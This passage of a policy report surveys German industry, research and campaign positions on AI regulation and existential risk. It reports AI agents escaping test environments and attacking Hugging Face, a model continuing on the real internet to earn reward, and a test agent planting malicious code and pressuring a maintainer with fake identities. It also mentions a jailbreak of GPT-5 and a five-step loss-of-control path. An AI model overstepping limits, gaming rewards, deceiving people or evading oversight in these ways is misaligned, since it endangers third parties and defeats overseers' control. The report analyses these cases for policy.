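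Bitkom proposes few measures that only make sense if AGI arrives. German pensions and health insurance depend heavily on contributions from wages, so the government would need another source of money if AI did much of the work. Bitkom mentions the challenge for employment, but its main answer is education and training. By Bitkom's own definition, AGI could do almost all the cognitive work that people might retrain for, so training would help much less after AGI arrives than in the years before.

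The competitiveness argument has a similar weakness. Bitkom thinks Germany and Europe need strong AI industries of their own to avoid becoming geopolitically irrelevant. Even if Germany had tripled its venture capital for AI start-ups between 2013 and 2024, it would have reached only about 8 percent of the American total. Bitkom accepts that no European country can close the gap alone and calls for European funds. But more modest goals, such as guaranteed access to foreign models, might be more realistic for the next few years.

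Only the sixth recommendation deals directly with the dangers Bitkom lists. It would help the government understand those dangers, but none of the six recommendations would impose new duties on developers.

In August, Bitkom (2026) commented on the government's AI roadmap, citing its own AGI paper and asking for more support for industrial foundation models. Such models could use German factories' data and may well be a good investment, but a model that predicts when a turbine will fail does little to prepare Germany for AGI.

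### The KI Bundesverband and AI-assisted cyberattacks

The KI Bundesverband bases its argument on a danger that already exists. On 7 May 2026 it sent a letter, *Europäische KI-Cybersouveränität* (Rothe, Abbou and colleagues, 2026), to members of the Bundestag, the Chancellery and nine ministries. The letter cites UK AISI's tests of Claude Mythos. Mythos was the first model to complete all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network, from first exploring it to taking it over, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

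The association concluded that Europe had no access to such models, no reliable picture of their abilities and no preparation for attackers who used them. It made four demands:

- European "cyber-AI stacks", meaning sets of AI tools that detect, analyse and repel attacks
- a place for AI models, as both targets and tools of attack, in the BSI's basic security standards and the national cybersecurity strategy
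- a national taskforce of experts from business, science and the security agencies
- public funding for research and red-teaming on AI models

The KI Bundesverband demanded an institute in its lobbying register entry of 29 June, three weeks after the National Security Council had decided to found one. The association attached the May letter as the supporting document, but the letter doesn't mention an institute.

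The danger is real, but three of the four demands would also give the association's members business or influence. AI companies could win the contracts for European defence tools, send experts to the taskforce and apply for the research money. The association also offers the help of its own cybersecurity working group. A taskforce whose members hope to sell the solution would be a poor judge of what the state should buy. The government could use the members' expertise to describe the problem, and then let companies outside the taskforce compete on equal terms for the contracts.

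European tools would also help more with detecting attacks than with finding security holes in advance. Suppose an attacker uses a frontier model to enter a hospital's network. A less capable European model could raise the alarm when an employee's account copies 10,000 patient files at night, because this is suspicious however the attacker got in. But the hospital would probably need a model about as capable as the attacker's to find the security hole beforehand. Until Europe has such a model, it depends on access to American or Chinese ones, even if it builds everything else itself.

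### What the manufacturers asked for

The BDI, the VDMA and the ZVEI wanted the Digital Omnibus to move AI in regulated products from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I to Section B, so that it would be regulated mainly through product law. The government pressed for similar relief.

ZVEI's *Industrielle KI im KI-Omnibus* (2026) gives the most detailed reasons. Under the original Act, a manufacturer would have to show compliance twice for the same product, with too few approved testing bodies and hardly any finished standards. Without standards, it might have to pay an outside body for a test it could otherwise do itself. Some rules also clash; for example, the laws on medical devices and AI use different concepts of risk and of substantial changes to a product.

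The ZVEI cites Commission estimates of 23,850 to 40,400 euros in extra costs for each high-risk product if the manufacturer can build on existing procedures, and up to 319,000 euros otherwise. The ZVEI has a good point that fixed costs hit industrial products hardest, since these usually sell in smaller numbers. A cost of 40,400 euros adds about 800 euros to each special press if a manufacturer sells 50 of them, but only 8 cents to each talking bear if a toy maker sells 500,000.

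The ZVEI's estimate of the total cost, 30 billion euros over five years, is harder to believe. At 40,400 euros per product, reaching that total would take more than 740,000 different high-risk products, and even at 319,000 euros it would take about 94,000. The total could include other costs, such as lost sales, but the ZVEI doesn't show how it calculated the figure.

The BDI (2026) went further in February. It wanted 24 more months for all high-risk duties, because companies might need up to 35 new standards and at least a year to introduce each one. It also wanted to abolish the fundamental rights impact assessment, which some users of high-risk AI have to carry out, arguing that it largely repeats an assessment under data protection law. The two assessments do overlap where the harm comes from personal data, but they overlap less where, for example, an exam program marks pupils with a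 disability unfairly while processing only the data it should.

The VDMA focused on machinery and wanted a narrower definition of "safety component", so that fewer AI systems would count as high-risk. It also opposed making outside tests compulsory just because a machine contains AI. It would rather have kept the original rules than accept a complicated compromise. The ZVEI was more flexible and, according to its *Industrial AI in the AI Omnibus*, was prepared to settle for one of the Council's weaker options.

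### Would product law have covered AI?

The manufacturers' associations denied that they wanted deregulation. The ZVEI said the AI requirements would remain but move into product law, and the VDMA argued that machine safety law was already strict, including for AI.

*Analyse zu KI-Anforderungen in der EU-Gesetzgebung und Auswirkungen eines Sektor-Exits* (2026), from the testing companies' TÜV AI.Lab, examined the rules for 12 product groups and found AI-specific requirements only in those for machinery. These requirements covered machines that keep changing their own behaviour or that move around autonomously.

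If the manufacturer trains the metal press's hand-detecting camera system once and then leaves it unchanged, the machinery rules on self-changing systems don't apply. General safety rules would still apply, but they wouldn't specifically require training images of hands in dark gloves.

TÜV AI.Lab expected a gap of 5 to 10 years before product laws contained equivalent AI rules. The ZVEI replied that the Commission could add them faster through delegated acts, which don't need a full new law. Five TÜV companies that earn money from testing own the lab, but anyone can check its main finding by reading the laws.

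The TÜV association also found allies without that interest. In March, it signed the open letter *Keine Fragmentierung der EU KI-Regulierung* (2026) with the testing company DEKRA and groups such as AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on the social effects of automated decisions, but no trade union signed. The signatories argued that a dozen separate sets of AI rules would create more bureaucracy for companies. *Narrowed AI Act scope risks fragmentation and leaves major consumer risks unaddressed* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, makes a similar objection and warns that the change could affect products such as children's toys.

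The deal of 7 May gave the manufacturers only part of what they wanted. According to Table.Media's *AI Omnibus* (2026), AI in machinery no longer automatically counts as high-risk, but most other products stayed in Section A. The BDI got 12 to 16 months of extra time instead of 24. Bitkom called the deal a good signal but said it fell short of what was necessary. BEUC's *AI Omnibus risks creating dangerous regulatory loopholes and weakening consumer protection* (2026) acknowledged that negotiators had blocked the most harmful proposals, but warned of dangerous gaps in what remained.

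For machinery, the feared gap may be much shorter than TÜV AI.Lab predicted. The Commission's AI requirements for machinery are due by the day in August 2028 when the high-risk duties for other products begin. If the Commission meets that deadline, the gap will be no longer for machine makers than for other manufacturers, although machine makers may learn the details very late. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises them to assess risks by current technical standards and the state of science until new standards exist, to avoid liability.

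### Fewer rules for products, more state for frontier models

Bitkom wants lighter rules for AI in products, and it wants the state to take a stronger role on frontier risks. The two demands concern different dangers. With an industrial press, for example, the manufacturer knows how it can injure someone, an injured worker can sue, and inspectors have decades of experience, so a second set of paperwork might add little.

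The state knows far less about frontier models than about presses, and lawsuits would do little to prevent an attack on a power grid. To prevent one, the state needs experts who can test models, and paperwork about presses would not provide them. On this view, cutting rules for products such as presses while building the capacity to test frontier models is a better use of limited staff.

The associations don't oppose every rule. The KI Bundesverband, for example, objected in its *Statement of the German AI Association on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) to scrapping companies' duty to make sure their staff understand AI. It also wanted the AI Act's definition of an AI system to cover systems that act autonomously, as long as the law didn't make "AI agents" a separate category. Covering these systems would help close a gap that the escapes of summer 2026 made obvious.

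The case against the associations is that their members save money under lighter product rules and also benefit from the institute, the data centres and the research, which the public pays for. Bitkom wants the institute to have no regulatory mandate, so a developer could use its tests and then ignore the results.

Some demands would also directly weaken the rules for frontier models. The BDI wants the EU to replace the computing threshold for systemic risk with a more flexible test, based on actual risks that no other law addresses. A better measure than computing power would be welcome, but under this test a developer could argue that its model's hacking skills no longer count because other laws already address cyberattacks on hospitals. If the Act's testing duties covered fewer models, the state would have to do more testing at its own expense.

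The BDI also asked for a wider exemption for research, development and testing, including tests under real-world conditions before a product goes on sale. This makes sense for a carmaker testing a parking assistant. For frontier models, the exemption could cover the phase in which OpenAI's agents broke out and attacked Hugging Face. The BDI made its request five months before the attack and could now limit it to systems that can't do such damage.

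The two positions are consistent as long as developers keep their own duties and the state's tests are added to them. Testing companies would like to help with these tests. TÜV Rheinland's *Evaluierung des EU-Vorschlags COM(2025) 836 (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026) asks for clear rules on testing GPAI models, and such testing could become a new market for these companies.

The associations could also answer the objection about cost by accepting that developers should pay. Lift manufacturers pay for the inspection of their lifts, but under Bitkom's plan taxpayers would spend at least 75 million euros a year testing models owned by some of the world's richest companies. Charging for each voluntary test would give developers a reason to refuse it and make the institute financially dependent on the companies it tests. A levy on all large providers, fixed by law, would avoid both problems, because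 developers would have to pay whether or not they liked the results.

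## How do German researchers and campaign groups weigh existential risk against present harms?

Most of the German researchers and campaigners who have taken a public position on AI risk put present harms first. Few treat extinction as a reason to act now, though most do not dismiss loss of control altogether. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch wants politicians to concentrate on the AI that companies already sell. PauseAI Germany, a citizens' group with about 100 members, wants a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence.

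AI researchers argued in 2023 about whether human-level AI was more than science fiction, and in August 2026 about what it meant that AI agents had left their test environments.

### What experts believed in December 2023

On 1 December 2023, four AI experts answered journalists' questions about AGI and alignment. The transcript, Science Media Center Germany's *Ist KI auf dem Weg zur Superintelligenz?* (2023), shows that none of them thought AGI was close, but they disagreed about whether to worry anyway.

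Kristian Kersting, a professor of machine learning in Darmstadt, didn't expect to see AGI in his lifetime. He told the journalists he had invested in Aleph Alpha. Marcus Liwicki, who works at a Swedish university, said language models merely reproduce what they have read. He said a model could eventually do maths if its training data contained enough maths exams, but he didn't count that as intelligence.

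Holger Hoos, a professor of AI in Aachen, agreed that AGI was a long way off but still wanted to ban research aimed at creating it. He thought society was unprepared, and that a robot that could do every job in a factory, for example, would make inequality much worse. He also saw no technical reason why progress should stop at the human level, and warned that an intelligent system could get around the safeguards built into it. He compared AGI to an asteroid, saying it would be foolish to start preparing only after discovering one that would hit in three years.

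Kersting replied that nobody discusses asteroids as if they mattered as much as climate change. He was afraid that people were using AGI as a smokescreen. Hoos conceded that AGI shouldn't dominate the public debate and that other problems were much more urgent, such as the use of existing AI to manipulate the 2024 elections. But he thought it wise for some researchers to study the risks of AGI, just as some astrophysicists study asteroids.

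Jessica Heesen, a media ethicist in Tübingen, was the most sceptical. She called completely unrealistic a popular scenario in which an AI, asked for a cure for lung cancer, kills everyone because there is no lung cancer without people. She said OpenAI had imagined a malicious superintelligence and conveniently supplied the tools to fight it, which she considered close to a marketing trick. Yet she also said that AI systems can get out of control, for example through feedback loops, and she wanted experts to check products by standard procedures before they go on sale. This demand was closer to Hoos's concern than her tone suggested.

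### What researchers said after the escapes of 2026

In August 2025, a week after OpenAI released GPT-5, Hoos said at a Science Media Center Germany briefing, *Sind Sprachmodelle ein Weg zu genereller künstlicher Intelligenz?* (2025), that AI systems were still very far from AGI, which for him includes emotional intelligence. He also said that even the people who train large models usually don't know exactly what the models can do. At the same briefing, Thilo Hagendorff, who studies AI ethics and safety in Stuttgart, warned against reading too much into the widespread disappointment with GPT-5. He saw a clear upward trend over three or four years. He had also used one AI model to talk GPT-5 out of its safeguards, and though this was difficult, he obtained instructions for making Molotov cocktails and information on cybercrime.

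After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, journalists wanted to know how likely a loss of control was. Science Media Center Germany's *Große Sprachmodelle* (2026), an unedited machine transcript of a briefing on 25 August, records the answers.

Jonas Geiping leads a research group at the ELLIS Institute and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, both in Tübingen. He said models from six months earlier couldn't have managed such a break-in, but newer ones can search for weaknesses for days or weeks. By loss of control he meant a model copying itself to a rented server and its developers losing track of it. He said this hadn't happened yet but was a question for the next year.

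Geiping traced the problem partly to training. Developers increasingly reward models for solving tasks, which can lead a model to give the solution more weight than the limits. He described records from UK AISI in which a model first assumed it was in a simulation, then noticed it might be on the real internet, and carried on because it could earn points.

Kersting objected to saying that models have motivation or "break out". He said that if a car went through the wall during a crash test and hit a spectator, people would ask about the safety precautions rather than marvel at how capable the car was. He pointed out that developers had turned down the safeguards in many of these tests. He also worried that Germany talked too much about risks and would lose access to the best models.

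He has a point about the language, but an agent's lack of motives doesn't help a hospital whose network it attacks. Geiping gave a similar answer, saying that what a system does matters more than the word for it. The comparison with the car also has a weakness, because engineers know how fast a car can go and can build the wall accordingly, and the car doesn't search it for gaps. According to Geiping, six months earlier nobody had seriously considered that a model could get out of that kind of test environment.

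Anne Lauscher, a professor of trustworthy AI in Hamburg, took a position between the two. She thinks the risk grows because people give capable models internet access, thousands of tools and more ambitious tasks, not simply because the models become more capable. Deployment is therefore the main thing to control, but it's still necessary to know what a model can do, since people choose its tasks and tools on that basis.

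### Research institutes, think tanks and signatories

Antonio Krüger of the DFKI saw faulty AI as the greatest danger. When the International AI Safety Report appeared, he said that AI that doesn't work as intended could gradually influence society once it is an important part of everyday life, according to the science news service idw. Researchers from the DFKI, CISPA and elsewhere also proposed the broad remit for a German institute.

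Krishna Gummadi, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems in Saarbrücken, is also concerned about reliability. AI agents now use hundreds of tools, such as search engines and calculators. In his interview with Hergersberg (2026), *Die Grundlagen der KI-Systeme sind wackelig* ("The foundations of AI systems are shaky"), Gummadi asks what happens when a tool gives the chatbot nonsense. An agent that acts on a false search result can do harm today, even without superintelligence, and the harm grows with the agent's permissions.

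The technology assessment institute ITAS in Karlsruhe studies the debate about whether AI could cause human extinction. In *Existential risk of AI*, ITAS invited experts to assess the technical conditions under which AI could threaten humanity's survival, and called such scenarios speculative. A 2026 review from the project, listed in ITAS's *Uncontrollable artificial intelligence*, examined the unstated assumptions behind these scenarios and found many bold claims with little to support them.

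KIRA takes the risk more seriously. Philip Fox, who works on AI policy there, co-authored the International AI Safety Report, according to Tech Policy Press' *Philip Fox*. When AI company heads and researchers signed the one-sentence statement on extinction in May 2023, KIRA's co-founder Charlotte Siegmann conceded that such talk "can feel like science fiction". The Decoder quotes her as still giving several reasons for concern, including misuse, competition, carelessness and the unsolved problem of control. Most of these are human failings, so her case doesn't depend on an AI with bad intentions. KIRA has mainly called for a national institute that studies AI-enabled threats to national security.

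The think tank interface, then called Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, published a map of the risks of general-purpose AI in 2023. The map grouped them into unreliability, misuse and systemic risks, and so covered both discrimination and biosecurity in one scheme.

The German signatories of CAIS's extinction statement, the *Statement on AI Risk*, include Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs. Hoos signed the March 2023 open letter that called for pausing the largest models for at least six months. He told the Humboldt Foundation, in *Europe must invest in AI*, that researchers should use the time to find the weaknesses of current systems and work out which rules they need. He saw no contradiction between such a pause and investing more in European AI.

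### AlgorithmWatch and PauseAI Germany

AlgorithmWatch set out its position in September 2025 in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. In it, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) write that they take long-term risks seriously, including those from increasingly powerful models, but they object to giving AGI so much attention while highly capable models already need rules.

Their main targets are two schools of thought. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out, often with numbers, how to do the most good. Longtermism, in their definition, is the idea that effects on the far future should dominate decisions. They make three criticisms:

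- **Determinism.** People who treat AGI as inevitable ask how to control it, and forget to ask whether anyone should build it.
- **False precision.** A survey of experts about AGI collects personal judgements about something that has never happened. It doesn't measure a frequency, as repeated coin tosses do.
- **False neutrality.** Nearly everyone wants to avoid extinction, so a focus on it looks impartial. But a calculation that counts future lives leaves little room for dignity or justice, which are hard to express as numbers.

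Suppose, for example, that a ministry can either protect 10,000 people from discrimination or lower the chance of extinction by one in a million. If a trillion people might live in the future, the second option saves a million lives on average (10^12 × 10^-6) and is far better by this calculation, although nobody could tell whether the ministry's measure had changed the odds by that much.

AlgorithmWatch proposes working on concrete harms instead, for example with tools for assessing effects on fundamental rights. It is open to borrowing quantitative and forecasting methods as long as using them doesn't mean neglecting rights.

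PauseAI Germany wants to stop the development of superintelligence until it is safe. The group joined the Bundestag's lobbying register in January 2026, when it had 101 members, and reported no spending on lobbying for 2025. According to Lobbyregister's *PauseAI Germany* (2026), the ban should end only if there is a broad scientific consensus that development is safe, and strong public approval. The group also demands:

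- an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that approves training runs and assesses safety
- technical thresholds for systems that need approval
- independent safety tests before deployment
- international checks on whether everyone complies

PauseAI wants Germany to press for the ban in the EU and at the UN. Its two conditions for ending the ban match those in the 2025 international Statement on Superintelligence, which the group promotes. The statement had more than 130,000 signatures, according to PauseAI's *Wir können den KI-Kontrollverlust noch verhindern*.

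| Who | Loss of control and extinction | What they want |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlgorithmWatch | Worth considering, but too speculative to set priorities | Accountability for existing AI; protection of fundamental rights |
| PauseAI Germany | The main danger | An international ban on developing superintelligence |
| KIRA | A serious concern, alongside misuse and carelessness | A scientific institute for AI and national security |
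| Hoos | Distant but serious (2023) | A ban on research that aims at AGI (2023) |
| Kersting | Distant, and a possible smokescreen (2023) | A sober debate that includes the benefits (2026) |
| Geiping | Hypothetical so far, possible soon (2026) | More secure test environments (2026) |
| Krüger | Greatest danger lies in faulty systems | Contributed to the International AI Safety Report |

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

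The distraction argument has three premises: politicians have limited time and money, extinction is so terrible that anyone who takes it seriously will neglect smaller harms, and large AI companies benefit when the public worries about future AI instead of the companies' current products.

Loi and colleagues make all three points. They report that the US foundation Open Philanthropy had given 336 million dollars to AI safety research. They also argue that a company loses nothing by worrying about superintelligence, because profits continue if AI stays under control and no longer matter if it doesn't. In 2023, Kersting noted as an example that Elon Musk had called for a six-month pause and then had his own AI system once the six months were over.

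The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, which is close to the FDP, makes an argument similar to AlgorithmWatch's. It wants more openness about who pays for research on existential risk and who advises politicians. But the foundation is wary of rules that result from public panic, while AlgorithmWatch wants stronger accountability.

The suspicion that warnings about existential risk serve AI companies' interests is a weak argument against groups that demand binding rules. A ban on superintelligence would stop the leading developers from building the product they are working towards, and mandatory tests before release would delay their current ones. The suspicion is more plausible when a company signs a warning and funds some research but opposes regulation. AlgorithmWatch also has an interest here, since groups that work on present harms presumably compete with safety researchers for grants and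 attention.

Two political scientists in Zurich, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, tested whether hearing about AI's existential risks makes people less concerned about its present harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), they showed news headlines to 10,800 people in the United States and Britain across three experiments. The headlines described AI as a catastrophic threat, its present effects on society, or its benefits. Participants were much more worried about present harms than about extinction. Headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms.

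For the public, that is good evidence against the second premise. A defender of the argument can reply that headlines in an experiment don't use up a ministry's budget, and that staff who spend a week on biological weapons can't spend the same week on hiring tools. But the known budget figures in Germany don't support this reply. The government expected supervision under the AI Act to cost about 49 million euros a year, while AISI Deutschland had no published budget in early December 2026.

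German opinion research provides less evidence about extinction. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Brauner and colleagues at RWTH Aachen, surveyed a representative sample of 1,100 people in Germany. Participants rated 71 statements about what AI might do in the future, in areas from medical care to warfare, by how likely, risky, useful and desirable each one was. They thought many of these developments likely, but often saw high risks and few benefits in them. Across the statements, expected likelihood was not significantly related to desirability.

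This suggests that Germans are uneasy about AI in general, and both AlgorithmWatch and PauseAI could cite it. It doesn't show which danger people want the government to tackle first, or whether concern about one reduces concern about the other.

### How much evidence does policy need?

The evidence argument is that the state should restrict companies only where someone has shown how a harm comes about. Researchers have shown this for discrimination, for example, and Lauscher says gender bias is still measurable in the best models. Nobody has shown a complete path from a language model to extinction, so on this view extinction risk should be researched but not yet regulated.

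Heesen made a similar argument in 2023, asking why a superintelligence should be malicious at all. Plattform Lernende Systeme adds that AGI is itself an unclear goal. Researchers define it by comparison with human intelligence, which has no agreed definition either, and the organisation's paper describes AGI as a screen onto which science, business and society project their own interests. A law banning AGI would also face this lack of an agreed definition.

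The best objection is that the incidents of 2026 supplied part of the missing path. A simplified version has five steps:

1. A model works around a limit in order to finish its task.
2. It finds security holes that its developers didn't know about.
3. It copies itself to computers that its developers don't control.
4. It stops people from finding and deleting the copies.
5. It becomes able to do catastrophic damage.

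The first two steps don't require malice. According to Geiping, models had taken both by August 2026, while the third was still hypothetical.

A sceptic can reply that the early steps are weak evidence for the later ones. If each of the remaining three steps had a 10 percent chance of following from the one before, the chance of all three would be 0.1 percent. At 50 percent each, it would be 12.5 percent. Nobody knows which figure is closer, and this is what Loi and colleagues mean by false precision.

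The list is still useful because testers can use it to decide what to look for. If a model copied itself out of a test environment and hid the copy, the case for binding rules would become much stronger. People who want more evidence should therefore support the tests that could produce it, including tests for abilities that seem remote. Kersting's criticism of careless tests also applies here, since a badly isolated test could cause the damage it is meant to study. Geiping mentioned disconnecting the test computers from the internet as a simple precaution.

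### Would proof come too late?

People who argue for precaution doubt that society can wait for complete proof. They reason that some damage is irreversible, that AI may develop faster than laws and safeguards, and that preparing early is a smaller burden than the catastrophe would be. Hoos's asteroid comparison is the best-known German version of this argument. Karl von Wendt, a German author and activist, makes a related point about psychology in an interview with Heil in *Künstliche Intelligenz außer Kontrolle?*. He notes that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman signed a warning about AI in 2023. Kahneman was not an AI expert, but he knew why people find it hard to judge risks that are both new and very large.

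The British computer scientist Stuart Russell told Handelsblatt (2026) that the first edition of his AI textbook, in 1994, ended with a chapter on what would happen if the field succeeded. At the time, he thought that dangerous systems were very far off and that researchers would find ways to prevent the risks, with real guarantees, once those risks became visible. He says his warnings don't make him an opponent of AI, just as someone who keeps nuclear reactors from exploding isn't a sceptic about nuclear power.

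AlgorithmWatch objects to the argument that even a 1 percent chance of extinction outweighs every present concern because of all the people who might live later. It says this reasoning can justify almost anything, and that a government could use it to override fundamental rights.

That objection works against a calculation with trillions of future people, but the precaution argument doesn't depend on them. Germany has about 84 million people, so a 0.1 percent chance that AI kills all of them corresponds to 84,000 expected deaths. That is about as many as German roads cause in 30 years at the current rate, and road safety is widely accepted as a political issue. The 0.1 percent is invented, and the true chance could be a thousand times smaller. But a ministry still has to decide how much to spend on the risk, even if it refuses to estimate it.

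How much precaution makes sense also depends on its drawbacks. Hoos's asteroid comparison supports a small team that watches for danger better than it supports a ban. Looking for asteroids costs little and restricts nobody, whereas a ban on AGI research would limit what scientists and companies may work on. Kersting would add that Germany could lose useful medicines and products. But Hoos thought in 2023 that specialised systems would bring most of the benefits, so people could give up AGI and still use other kinds of AI.

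PauseAI's proposal also raises practical questions. Developers often don't know what a model can do until they have trained it, so they can't say in advance whether a training run will produce a superintelligence. The group's thresholds are meant to address this, but any threshold will cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. It is also unclear who would decide whether there is a scientific consensus. If a few prominent researchers could block a finding of consensus, a temporary ban might become permanent. Some supporters of a ban would accept that outcome, but they should be open about it.

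### Can the same rules serve both aims?

Some measures could reduce both present harms and catastrophic risks. Developers who must test their models before release, report serious incidents and pay for damage have reason to look for biased answers as well as dangerous abilities. Heesen's call for product checks is consistent with this approach. Loi and colleagues concede that work on present accountability and work on long-term safety could in theory inform each other.

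Lauscher found that the filters companies build around their models block harmless requests more often when these mention certain groups or use certain languages, which is a form of unequal treatment. She also says that a model's safety training fails more easily with unusual requests, including those in less common languages. Testing a model in several languages could therefore reveal both faults that shut out ordinary users and faults that let in attackers.

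Present harms could also lead to existential risk. The 2024 paper *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* contrasts a sudden catastrophe with one that builds up from many smaller disruptions. AlgorithmWatch describes a similar path, in which human rights violations weaken democracies, which can then no longer cooperate with others, and the world fails to deal with threats to its survival. Krüger's worry about gradual influence on society is similar, although he didn't connect it with extinction.

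Loi and colleagues nevertheless doubt that the two camps can work together. They argue that dialogue is impossible as long as one side assigns such overwhelming value to preventing extinction that it can't treat present harms as comparably important. A second, practical objection is that a test for gender bias doesn't show whether a model would copy itself to a rented server, and a lawyer who handles discrimination cases can't examine a test environment for security holes.

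But people don't have to agree on a moral theory to support the same law. A trade unionist and an insurer may both want safer machines, one to protect workers and the other to save money. The practical objection is harder to answer, because common rules still need separate tests and experts, and someone has to divide the money between them.

Efforts to address existential risk and present harms overlap in incident reporting, but only partly. Wählisch reports that in July 2026 one of UK AISI's test agents tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and invented identities to put pressure on the person who maintained it. UK AISI disclosed the case and set out to change how it tests. Other laboratories can use such a report to secure their own tests, and software projects can use it to recognise fake contributors, whether they are created by an escaped agent or an ordinary criminal.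 A report about a biased hiring tool would need to reach different people, but the same office could handle it.

Elections may offer the best opportunity for cooperation in Germany. AlgorithmWatch found that the safeguards companies had built into language models against false information about German regional elections didn't reliably recognise and protect regional candidates. Hoos called election manipulation an urgent danger of existing AI, and Bitkom wants AISI Deutschland to study mass manipulation as one of the gravest dangers of frontier models. An institute testing a new model for this danger could start with the regional candidates from AlgorithmWatch's work.
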